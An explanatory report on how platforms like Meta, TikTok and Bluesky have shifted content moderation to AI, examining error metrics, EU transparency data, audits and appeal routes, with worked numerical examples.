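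eDiscovery Today's *Meta's Automated AI Moderation Systems Are the Latest to Go Rogue* (2026) reports that Meta's automated systems have increasingly handled appeals as well as bans, and quotes a notice that told users "You cannot request another review of this decision." This is a secondary account and doesn't establish how many people received such notices. It also sits awkwardly with Meta's promise that people make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. Both could be accurate if many users never get as far as that final decision.

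### How many people are left to ask?

Most of what is known about the people who remain comes from newspapers with sources inside the companies. For example, the Financial Times reported in June 2026 that language models had taken over half of Meta's human review requests, a change that The Decoder places in 2025. The newspaper's sources said the move would save billions of dollars and that Meta was pursuing it mainly to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denied this and said it was improving quality. According to heise online, Meta also rejected the staff's complaint that it lacked good measures of the models' performance.

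Meta's reported target of having AI handle nine in ten reviews for some content by the end of 2026 is hard to reconcile with a gradual transition. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* reported that when Meta announced the change in March, it said the shift would take place "over the next few years". According to Infobae, Meta also says in its Transparency Center that it will let AI lead enforcement only where the technology consistently beats its current methods in every test. The target could be consistent with that condition if the models passed those tests early, but Meta has not published the tests.

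The Guardian then published anonymous interviews with several Meta employees on 25 November. They described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. One employee had tried to raise problems with particular moderation teams and found that they no longer existed, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*. The cuts had affected both cheaper contractors and full-time staff who handled complicated cases. The employee said that even people who knew someone at Meta now found it much harder to reach anyone who could help.

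Together, the two reports suggest that the remaining reviewers could be busier than before, even though models have taken over much of the work. If 30 reviewers handle 3,000 requests a day, each has 100. If models then take half of the requests and the team shrinks to ten, each reviewer has 150. Those requests would probably also be harder, because an operator would sensibly give the easy cases to the models first. The two newspapers may have been describing different teams, so this is only a possibility, but a drop in requests doesn't prove that the remaining reviewers have enough time.

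Employees also told the Guardian that some moderation decisions were hard to explain, even for people inside the company. Arab 48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that, according to one employee, thousands of constantly changing factors affect how the systems rank and classify posts. Some staff did not rule out political influence on the algorithms but said it was hard to verify. Meta denied enforcing its rules selectively by political affiliation or cause. It said that users can appeal, that most of its account removals in Brazil had followed court orders or electoral rules, and that its newest systems make fewer mistakes than people do.

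The Guardian also cited figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship and recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Infobae reports that 514 of these were on Meta's platforms, compared with 210 in the whole of 2025, though several outlets attribute all 657 to Meta. Even 514 is a steep rise. Part of the rise could come from the group becoming better known, and a recorded incident isn't necessarily a mistake or the work of AI.

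The same group could document a response in only about a third (98) of the 296 cases in which the user reportedly appealed. Nobody knows whether a person wrote those responses.

The Independent reported on 1 July 2026 that TikTok planned to cut around 300 jobs from its trust and safety team in Dublin and rely more on AI, according to EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*. TikTok said that automated technology made 97% of its removals between January and April, and that 99% of what AI removed came down before anyone reported it. Some of the affected moderators said they did not believe the technology was ready to replace human oversight.

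TikTok's percentages don't settle that disagreement, because they cover only content that TikTok removed. They leave out every fake it missed, and both figures count wrongful removals the same as correct ones. The 97% is also weak evidence that people are doing less, much weaker than the Dublin cuts. If human removals stayed at 3 million while automated ones rose from 47 million to 97 million, the automated share would rise from 94% to 97% without anyone losing a job.

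#### The case for replacing reviewers

The Haifa case partly supports the companies. People failed to review that video because they had too much to read, but a language model could have read all nine reports and the comments within minutes. The Oversight Board's co-chairs accept much of this argument. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues write that better models could catch violations at a scale people cannot reach, reduce wrongful removals, and spare reviewers from horrifying material. They also warn that the models still struggle with sarcasm and coded language, and that Meta's safeguards must keep pace with fast-moving crises.

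Reading more posts would solve only part of the problem, because the Haifa video also needed someone with the power to label it. The Board recommended clearer channels for automated systems and ordinary reviewers to pass such posts to the policy teams. If Meta uses models to read every report but cuts the teams that receive the difficult ones, the backlog could move from the first review queue to those teams.

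Those teams also need people who speak the right languages. Meta had fact-checkers in Israel and the Philippines during the war, but none in Iran. Some employees told the Guardian that changes to Meta's algorithms in late 2023 had sharply reduced the visibility of posts about Palestine. According to Key4biz, Meta responded that it had introduced tools to direct posts to moderators who better understand Arabic dialects. This is sensible, but it depends on having enough of those moderators.

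### Two episodes from 2020

Platforms have sharply reduced human review before. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed offices, YouTube announced that its software would remove more videos without a person checking them first. It later said it had to choose between removing too little and removing too much, and chose to remove too much. From April to June it took down about 11.4 million videos, up from 6.1 million in the previous three months.

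YouTube expected more mistakes and assigned extra staff to appeals. Users appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, but the share of successful appeals rose from 25% to 50%, and YouTube restored about 160,000 videos. By September it was bringing human reviewers back.

People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the success rate does not mean that half of all the removals were wrong. But the restored videos are probably only some of the videos removed by mistake, because staff who handle appeals can't correct a decision that nobody contests. If 5% of the removals that nobody appealed were also wrong, that would be about 550,000 more videos, over three times as many as YouTube restored.

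Most of those removals had nothing to do with disinformation, and today's language models are far better than the classifiers of 2020. The YouTube episode is still a useful comparison because the company treated the change as temporary, warned that accuracy would suffer, and generally did not penalize users for videos no person had reviewed. Meta says its change will make enforcement more accurate, so it has less reason to keep extra people ready to handle mistakes.

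The other episode began on 14 October 2020, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, when the New York Post published an article based on files from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate. Facebook reduced the article's distribution while it waited for fact-checkers. Andy Stone, who explained the No Kings suspension six years later, announced the demotion that day, so staff knew about it and supported it.

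Mark Zuckerberg recalled in a 2022 interview that the demotion lasted five or seven days, a quarter to a third of the time left before the election. In an August 2024 letter to the House Judiciary Committee, he wrote that the reporting had turned out not to be Russian disinformation and that Facebook should not have demoted it. He added that the company no longer demoted posts in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers.

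The laptop story and the Haifa video both had to wait for a fact-checker, and Facebook's handling of them in the meantime mattered more than any eventual verdict. Facebook limited the spread of the laptop story, which it could not show to be false, and later apparently did not limit the spread of the Haifa video, which was fake. Both defaults carry risks, and Meta still uses both outside the United States. Some of its systems demote a post while it waits for review and others only add it to the queue, depending on the type of system, the country and the language.

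A time limit would reduce the harm from either default. A demotion could end after a few hours unless a person renewed it, and a post still spreading could move up the queue the longer it waited. Both measures need someone to be available when the time runs out.

### Five ways to miss the moment

These failures differ in where the case got stuck, and so in what would have helped.

| What went wrong | Example | What might have helped |
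|---|---|---|
| Never queued | Nine user reports about the Haifa video did not lead to a human review | Ranking that considers reports, reach and a current crisis together |
| Queued but unread | The same video waited for fact-checkers | More fact-checkers, or ratings that cover more versions of a video |
| Reviewed by another machine | Software restored the No Kings account, but may repeat its own errors in other cases | A different kind of check, with a person for severe penalties |
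| Reviewed too late | Meta's policy teams considered a label for the Haifa video after five months | A deadline, and correction of copies still in circulation |
| Reviewed by someone without the language or authority | An ordinary reviewer could not have applied a "High Risk AI" label | Reviewers who know the dialect and can apply the label or escalate |

The cases that never enter a review queue will be the hardest for outsiders to count. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reported that Meta decided which posts would get no human review based partly on how serious the threat was and how many people were likely to see them. The company declined to say how many user reports its moderators never reviewed.

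A single case can fail at several of these points, which limits what any one improvement can do. Suppose a wrong decision has a 50% chance of entering a queue for human review, a 40% chance of being read once it is there, a 50% chance that this happens in time, and an 80% chance that the reader knows the language and has the authority to act. The chance that a suitable person sees it in time is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8%. If the operator hired enough people to read twice as much of the queue, the figure would rise to only 16%.

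## What can auditors and researchers check?

Outsiders can't see a platform's review queues, so most of what they know about its error rates comes from the company's own figures. EU law now also requires a public database of moderation decisions, regular reports and yearly audits, and some researchers run their own tests. Outsiders can learn a fair amount about wrongful removals from these sources, but much less about missed fakes and very little about demotions.

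### How Meta estimates its own errors

Meta publishes two main measures for Facebook and Instagram. To estimate precision, it samples the posts it acted on, and people label each one as violating or not. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same post, with a third to settle disagreements. The precision figure covers most, but not all, of Meta's enforcement.

Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that go to violating content. Meta samples views instead of posts, so a post that many people saw is more likely to enter the sample. If 20 of every 10,000 views showed a violation, prevalence is 0.20%. Meta leaves out private messages. For very rare violations, it can publish only an upper limit. For example, if 10,000 randomly sampled views contained no violations, Meta could be 95% confident only that prevalence was below about 0.03%. On a platform with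 10 billion views a day, that could mean up to about 3 million violating views a day.

Both measures depend on the labels. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, so users may have seen no more nudity than before. If such changes can raise the figure for nudity by about half, labels for false news are probably even less stable, because the labeller has to find out what happened.

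### Two true statements about wrongful removals

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives two very different error rates for the same mistakes. Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram. But about one removal in ten was wrong, as more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct.

Both percentages can be true because they are shares of different totals. Suppose users produced 200 billion posts and comments, and Meta removed 0.8% of them, or 1.6 billion. If 10% of those removals were wrong, Meta made 160 million mistakes, which is only 0.08% of everything users produced. Anyone judging how far to trust a removal needs the larger percentage, because the smaller one mostly reflects the huge number of posts that nobody would have considered removing.

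An operator can also reduce the smaller percentage just by removing less content, as Social Media Today pointed out about these results. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) made an earlier claim with the same weakness, that the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. If a platform went from 1,000 removals with 200 mistakes to 250 removals with 50, it would have cut mistakes by 75%, but one removal in five would still be wrong.

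Meta improved its reporting by publishing precision, the share of removals that were correct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of the first half of 2026. Precision doesn't measure missed violations, and an overall average can hide low precision in one category. If 2% of removals were for misinformation and only half of those were correct, while the other 98% had a precision of 92%, the average would still be about 91%.

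An average over time can hide problems too. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called a very brief period. Meta's summary doesn't give the dates or the number of posts. If false positives doubled for the three days before an election, in a quarter that otherwise had 90% precision, precision for the whole quarter would fall only to about 89.7%.

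### Do Meta's models make fewer mistakes than people?

According to The Decoder, Meta bases its claim that its language models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations on tests it has run since March 2026. Even if both figures are correct, the models could be removing more posts that break no rules than people did. The table shows an illustrative test on 10,000 posts, 1,000 of which are violations.

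| | Reviewers | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 800 | 880 | 10% more |
| Violations missed | 200 | 120 | 40% fewer |
| Innocent posts wrongly flagged | 200 | 228 | 14% more |
| All errors | 400 | 348 | 13% fewer |

To judge the claim, outsiders would need separate figures for the two kinds of error and an account of how Meta chose the posts. A fair test would sample posts at random from live traffic, add extra posts from rare categories, and correct the results for those additions. If Meta tested only posts that an older classifier had flagged, the results would not cover violations that classifier missed. Reviewers and models should also judge the same posts independently, using the same policy and information.

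The reference labels, which determine which decisions count as correct, matter just as much. If they came from the experienced reviewers with whom Meta compares its models, the test would miss any mistakes that the reviewers and models share. The models could also have an advantage over ordinary reviewers. Heise online reports that their training included past appeal decisions, so they may have learned to imitate the people who produced the labels.

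For disinformation, the best reference labels would come from researchers who investigated each claim once the facts were clear. Auditors could then compare those labels with what the model and the reviewers decided when the post was new.

The sample must also be fairly large. Suppose reviewers are wrong 10% of the time and a model makes 13% fewer errors, so it is wrong 8.7% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, Meta would need about 7,900 decisions each from the reviewers and the model if they judged separate samples of posts. It would need the same number for each language it wanted to test separately. If both judged the same posts, Meta would probably need fewer decisions.

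Meta could settle most of these questions by publishing the test. The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, have asked it to share its results, including those from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail. They have also offered to assess the systems independently.

### When AI also does the measuring

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest (2026), describes such a system. A language model labels a fresh sample every day, about 15 times faster than people could and at less than a tenth of the cost. A daily figure can reveal a sudden rise in violations that a quarterly average would hide.

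But when violations are rare, even a tiny error rate can badly distort the result. Let p be the true prevalence, r the share of violations that the model recognises, and f the share of innocent views that it wrongly labels as violations. The measured prevalence is

r × p + f × (1 − p).

With p = 0.1%, r = 90% and f = 0.1%, the result is 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure, and about half of the violations it counts are false. An operator that knows r and f can correct for this:

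p = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f).

The operator still needs reliable human labels to find r and f. Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people before it uses a new measure, and keeps checking samples afterwards. Outsiders can't check the resulting prevalence levels for sensitive policies, because Pinterest keeps them confidential.

A more serious problem arises if the model that measures prevalence tends to miss the same violations as the model that enforces the rules. Prevalence counts views of violations, many of which the enforcement model missed. Suppose these missed fakes account for 0.10% of views. Ignoring false positives, labellers who recognised 90% of them would report a prevalence of 0.09%. A measuring model that missed most of the same fakes might detect only 30% and give a figure of 0.03%. If an operator introduced the same new model for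 both jobs, measured prevalence could fall without users seeing any less disinformation.

In Meta's latest figures, the measured prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. That may well be right, though part of the fall could come from a change in method, because Meta had also said that it would start using AI in its measurements. Meta could check by having people relabel a sample from each period without telling them which period it came from.

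Some systems rely on people even less. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) groups content by a model's score and measures the share of violations in each group once, on a labelled sample. It then estimates prevalence from the number of views in each group. This is useful for comparing two versions of a product quickly, but it would be a poor way to discover a new kind of fake that the model gives a low score.

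### What the EU requires platforms to disclose

The Digital Services Act requires a platform that restricts a post or an account to send the user a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists what the statement must contain, including the facts behind the decision, the rule it relies on, whether the platform used automated means, and how the user can contest it. Online platforms also send each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission runs.

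Platforms must also publish regular reports that include the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. Until recently each company used its own format. A common template has applied since July 2025, and the largest services must now report twice a year, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The first of these reports were due at the end of February 2026.

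Maynard notes in *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data* that the template includes indicators of both precision and recall for automated detection. Recall would be particularly valuable, but its meaning depends on how the platform looks for violations its software missed. Suppose there are 10,000 fakes, of which the software catches 6,000 and users report another 1,000. If the platform counts only the 7,000 it knows about, it will report a recall of 86%. The true figure is 60%, which the platform could estimate only by checking a random sample of posts that neither the software nor users flagged.

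#### How reliable are the data?

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first standardised reports from eight social media platforms with the 630 million statements they had sent to the database in the second half of 2025. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness.

Half of X's statements arrived at least 30.9 days after the decision, and X sent almost none for the first 56 days of the period. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, and it sent nothing on 36 days. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually reported on the same day. A researcher who checked the database in the week before an election would therefore have found most of that week's decisions missing for X and TikTok.

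Some numbers were hard to believe. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. The legal definition of a user also includes companies and visitors, but YouTube's figure was still 65% higher than the number of residents, businesses and monthly foreign tourists combined.

The data are also unreliable on whether a person took part in a decision. Earlier studies that Trujillo and colleagues cite found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of solely automated moderation in their periodic reports, while their database entries described the same actions as not fully automated. Both can be right only if the companies used different definitions in each. Trujillo and colleagues found that some platforms still use different procedures for the two kinds of report and submit conflicting information as a result. Even consistent data would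 not show how much the person did, since a removal counts as not fully automated even if a reviewer approved it after three seconds.

#### What can 1.58 billion decisions reveal?

The database is most useful if it shows how moderation changes during high-stakes events such as elections. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements from the eight months around the European elections of June 2024. It found no significant change in what the platforms reported, although several had described special election measures in their risk assessments. TikTok, for example, had described new automated measures created for the elections.

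Tessa and colleagues give two possible explanations. The platforms may have changed very little, or the categories in the database may have hidden the changes. Many statements use broad categories and leave out optional details. If a platform started removing fake election news and recorded it only as a breach of its terms of service, the entries would look much like those for spam. Researchers can't read the posts to find out, because the database doesn't include or link to them.

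The database also contains only decisions to act, so if a platform had ignored every fake in the last week of the campaign, its entries could still have looked normal.

### What the yearly audits test

The largest services must also undergo an independent audit every year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared the reports for 23 services. Auditors gave negative opinions on 6% of the obligations they examined, down from 11% a year earlier, but 19 of the 23 services still received a negative opinion overall.

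The overall opinions are a poor way to compare companies. X's auditors gave no negative opinion on any single obligation, but they gave a negative opinion overall because the Commission had so many investigations open. Facebook and Instagram's auditors gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

In 43% of the audit reports, auditors gave a negative opinion on whether the service promptly told people what it had decided about content they reported and how they could challenge the decision. Auditors also found that many statements of reasons lacked information on automation, some were duplicates, and some never reached the public database.

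The law requires services to publish accuracy indicators for their automated tools in each EU language, but some did not. Without these indicators, outsiders can't tell whether a tool is less accurate in languages with fewer speakers.

These opinions mostly concern whether a company has the required procedures and reports. A service could meet most of these requirements while its classifier still made many mistakes. An auditor could test the decisions themselves by having independent experts label 1,000 randomly chosen removals. If the experts found 9% to be wrong, the margin of error would be less than two percentage points either way. That would be enough to check a figure like Meta's 91%, although each language or type of violation would need its own sample.

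### A voluntary code becomes part of the law

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Conduct on Disinformation. It became part of the Digital Services Act's framework in July 2025, and a yearly independent audit now covers the commitments large platforms have made under it. Google, Meta and TikTok have signed the code. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* does not list X.

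On 24 September 2026 the Commission published the companies' reports for the first half of the year. Meta had removed 5,455,002 ads from Facebook and Instagram, including 67,225 for breaking its rules on misinformation or inauthentic behaviour, according to Medienmanager's *Was Plattformen gegen Desinformation unternehmen*. Those 67,225 ads were about 1.2% of the total. As Medienmanager points out, a count of removed ads doesn't show how many similar ads the company missed, how long the removed ones had been online or how many people saw them. The count also excludes ordinary posts, such as the French coup video.

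In Meta's previous *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report, for the second half of 2025, the summary gives more than 6 million ads removed for violating the misinformation policy, but a table gives a total of just over 250,000 for harmful health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour and interference with voting or the census. The figures may cover different rules, but a reader who quoted only one could be wrong by a factor of 24.

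The table also contains inconsistent entries. For Germany, it lists over 23,000 ads removed under those policies and over 21,000 removed for any reason, although the second figure should include the first. Meta (2026) updated the report in June and may have corrected some of these numbers.

Comparing the two half-years doesn't help much either. If the 250,000 and the 67,225 covered the same rules and countries, removals fell by about 73%. Advertisers may have tried to spread less disinformation, Meta may have become worse at catching it, or Meta may have changed what it counted. The Commission plans to discuss the companies' commitments with them but has not set a date. It could usefully ask Meta how many people saw each removed ad, which Meta should be able to calculate because it charges for showing ads.

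### Tests that outsiders can run themselves

Researchers can use test accounts to check platforms without relying on what the platforms report. They publish material whose origin they know and watch what happens to it, as Indicator did to check AI labels. This reveals missed fakes, at least among the researchers' own posts. But a new account with no followers may get different treatment from an established one. Researchers also can't responsibly spread a convincing false report of a coup to see whether anyone stops it.

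Researchers can instead save a random sample of new posts and return later to see which have disappeared. This covers real users, but it needs a lot of labelling. If 0.1% of posts were disinformation, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten cases. If the platform had removed six of them, the researchers could conclude only that its recall was probably between 31% and 83%.

A missing post isn't proof of moderation either. The maker of the coup video deleted it himself, but researchers who saw only that it was gone might have credited Facebook with removing it. Researchers would also miss anything that software blocked or removed before they could save it.

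#### What can timing reveal about human involvement?

Bluesky publishes a log of its moderation labels, so researchers can measure how long each label took. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) did this for more than 10 million labels from 2025. They assumed that software applied most labels that arrived within seconds, and that people were probably involved in those that took hours or days.

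The median delay in labelling was 5.5 seconds for pornography, 8.4 days for rude posts and 10.8 days for threats. The longer delays suggest manual labelling, and Bluesky confirms in its transparency report that people apply the labels for rudeness, threats and intolerance by hand.

Delay can still mislead auditors about whether a person reviewed a post. Labels for sexual art took a median of 10.8 days, although Bluesky's 2025 report listed none of them as manual. According to an earlier Bluesky report, moderators mostly applied this label after users appealed a mistaken automatic one. On another platform, software working through a backlog could apply a label late without anyone looking at the post. The method also can't measure how carefully a person looked.

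#### How accurate were Bluesky's labels?

Singh and colleagues also checked Bluesky's labels and report the same 83.7% agreement as Majumdar and colleagues, apparently from the same 1,000 posts. Those posts were spread evenly over nine categories, but pornography made up about 70% of Bluesky's labels in these categories, and the researchers agreed with every pornography label they checked. The 83.7% figure therefore understates the labels' overall precision, which is about 95% when the results are weighted by how often Bluesky used each label. Precision for rude posts was only 51%, although the researchers often judged replies without seeing the rest of the conversation.

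The researchers then read 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled six. That is a recall of 22%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be between about 11% and 41%. All six had labels that software normally applies. Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 harmful posts that would have needed a manual label, probably because moderators mostly see what users report to them.

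Bluesky has also published the code for its automatic rules, which let the researchers investigate why the software missed some harmful posts. An outside company's classifier scores each image, and Bluesky's rules turn the scores into labels. The researchers ran this process on 336 labelled image posts. It flagged 311 of them, so it was a good substitute for the real system. They then examined 36 harmful posts that it had missed. In 22 cases, a relevant score was fairly high but below the threshold. In the other 14, the classifier had detected something that Bluesky's rules did not cover.

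Bluesky could catch the 22 by lowering its thresholds, but the study doesn't show how many innocent posts it would also flag. The published rules date from 2024 and may have changed since. None of the labels in the study covers false news, so the error rates don't measure how well Bluesky handles disinformation. The study is most valuable for showing what outsiders can learn when a platform publishes both its decisions and its rules. On Facebook or TikTok, outsiders could not have told whether a threshold was too high or a rule was missing.

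### Who can find misses and demotions?

| Source | Can it reveal missed fakes? | Can it reveal demotions? |
|---|---|---|
| Published precision | No | Probably not, since Meta explains the figure in terms of removed posts |
| Published prevalence | Yes, if the labellers recognise them | No |
| EU database | No | Yes, if the platform reports them, but without the posts |
| Test accounts | Yes, among the researchers' own posts | Only large ones, after many repetitions |
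| Tracked posts | Yes, if researchers check the posts that stay up | Rarely |
| Bluesky's public log | Only alongside a sample of unlabelled posts | No, it records labels and not how feeds rank posts |

Demotions are difficult to detect from outside because posts get few views for many ordinary reasons. Suppose the views of similar posts typically vary by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. A researcher would need about 33 posts of the suspect kind and 33 comparable posts to have an 80% chance of detecting a demotion that halved views, and about 1,400 of each for one that cut views by 10%. Even then, the difference might mean only that people found the suspect kind of post less interesting.

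The platform's ranking records show whether the system demoted content. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data, and new rules have recently expanded this option. In the 2025 audits, no service received a negative opinion on its data-access duty, but KPMG adds that auditors did little testing and that investigations were still open. Research cited by Trujillo and colleagues found substantial barriers to getting the data.

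A researcher with access could ask for a random sample of demoted posts, with the reason for each demotion, when it began and ended, and whether anyone reviewed it. Independent labellers could then estimate how many demotions were mistakes. A second sample, of widely viewed posts that the platform left alone, would show how many fakes it missed.

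## Who can reverse a decision or stop a system?

People who can get a post restored often can't change the system that removed it. Meta once mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence to a bank of images whose copies are removed automatically. Users won nearly all their appeals, but the system kept removing other copies. In the EU, anyone who disagrees with a decision about a post can ask the platform to review it and can also go to an outside body. Only the company can change the system, though a regulator or a court can force it to.

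### Two rounds of appeal

The platform itself handles the first review. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain about a restriction, free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, so the procedure covers missed fakes as well as wrongful removals. Platforms may not decide complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

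For a removed post, the law requires more than Meta promises users elsewhere, since Meta publicly commits to a human decision only when a user loses an account. But the law doesn't specify how much work the person has to do. A platform could have a model draft every decision and a reviewer approve it, and reviewers often accept a machine's wrong answers.

Some appeals get no review. In a case the Oversight Board decided in June 2026, Meta's software had flagged a reportedly AI-generated, sexualised Instagram video of a woman as potentially harmful and likely to go viral, but had not prioritised it for human review. Two users reported the video. One of them appealed to Meta, where nobody reviewed the post, and then to the Board.

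Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users a second way to challenge a platform's decision, by taking the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) describes how one such body, based in Dublin, handles a dispute. Its staff ask the platform for the post and judge whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. If the platform hasn't sent the post after 30 days, they may use a link that still works or decide in the user's favour by default. Decisions took 65 days on average. A decision after that long may still help someone who has lost an account, but it is far too late for most viral posts.

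The Centre doesn't take cases about impersonation or illegal content. Meta removed the fake RTÉ bulletin for impersonation, but if Meta had left it up, the Centre could not have heard a complaint. A newer body, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), opened on 8 September to hear disputes about illegal content, including deepfakes. Users pay nothing, and platforms pay the costs of cases they lose.

### What has the Appeals Centre found?

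Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Where it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 74% of the time, up from 59% in its previous report.

However, the Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* reports that the Centre reviewed the content in fewer than 5,000 of its more than 16,800 decisions. In another 10,000, mostly about suspended accounts, the platform had not supplied the content and the user won by default. The Centre decided a further 1,950 for the platform because the platform's reply indicated that the dispute fell outside Article 21. A user who wins by default still doesn't know whether the suspension was justified, and the platform can ignore the result.

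The table shows how often the Centre overturned each platform's decisions after reviewing the content. The two reporting periods overlap by six months.

| Platform | All cases, Oct 2025–Sept 2026 | Removed posts, Apr 2025–Mar 2026 | Posts left up, Apr 2025–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 93% | No figure | 53% |
| TikTok | 77% | 49% | 63% |
| Instagram | 75% | 47% | 71% |
| Facebook | 67% | 55% | 55% |

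YouTube's 93% figure provides almost no evidence about wrongful removals, because nearly all the YouTube content the Centre reviewed must still have been online. The Centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content that it could no longer view publicly, and Google provided only two.

Scams account for little of the rise in the overall rate from 59% to 74%. The Centre found that platforms had wrongly left up 86% of about 1,000 reported scams, but without those cases the overall rate would still be about 71%. The rate could have risen because moderation got worse or because complainants got better at choosing strong cases.

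The figures for misinformation are different. In the year to March 2026, the Centre agreed with all 12 of the misinformation removals it reviewed and with 214 of 310 decisions to leave reported misinformation up, but it overturned 70% of decisions to leave up reported hate speech. The more likely reason is that platforms' rules ban less misinformation, though platforms may be better at judging it. Meta, for example, removes false content only if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. The Centre applies the platform's own rules, so any review of the French coup video would have used the same rules that Meta said the video didn't break.

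A platform may do nothing even after a user clearly wins a dispute. In March 2026, the non-profit International Media Support disputed a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to make a real newsreader deliver a false script about Russian missiles. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April. Three other organisations had received more than 1,000 decisions between them, and the Centre knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. Some users do get results. Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture in March 2026, about three months after the complaint.

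### Why a success rate is not an error rate

Users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission does not break this down by platform. It also reports that outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025.

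These percentages don't measure the share of all decisions that were wrong, because people choose whether to appeal. If a platform removes 1 million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly, and decides every appeal correctly, the share of appeals that succeed may still differ from 10%, because it depends on which users appeal.

| Wrongful removals appealed | Correct removals appealed | Successful appeals | Failed appeals | Success rate |
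|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 53% |
| 5% | 2% | 5,000 | 18,000 | 22% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 20,000 | 4,500 | 82% |

The error rate is 10% in every row. In the second row, most people with a good case have given up, perhaps because the form is hard to find or useless. The success rate falls by more than half, and the company could present this as evidence that its moderation has improved.

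In preliminary findings from October 2025, the Commission concluded that people appealing Meta's decisions on Facebook and Instagram could not explain why they disagreed or attach evidence, EUbusiness reported. This is a particular handicap in disputes about disinformation, where the decisive facts are often outside the post. If Meta mistook a photographer's genuine picture for an AI image, the photographer could not send the original file, and the second reviewer would have no more evidence than the first.

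On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made promises from Meta legally binding, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users will get a text box for their explanation and will be able to attach up to three files, and that the tool for reporting illegal content will be two clicks away instead of 11 to 20.

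Meta settled and so avoided a possible fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram*. The Commission is still investigating how Meta handles disinformation and how visible it makes political content.

The new form will help only if reviewers have time to read what users send. If reviewers spent three minutes on each appeal instead of 69 seconds, the same staff could decide fewer than 40% as many.

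### What can the Oversight Board order?

Meta must carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes a case in which the Board used this power on 17 September 2026. Someone had altered a news interview with a young volunteer who campaigned for better education about women's health. In the fake version, she said she held a new official health role and ate junk food while giving advice about eating. Meta had left the video up because its rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" did not cover invented actions.

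The Board overturned that decision 91 days after selecting the case, and Meta said it would comply within seven days. Meta also promised to act on identical content in the same context where technically and operationally possible. That should help with reposts, but anyone could make a similar video of another campaigner, and the gap in the rule would remain until Meta closed it.

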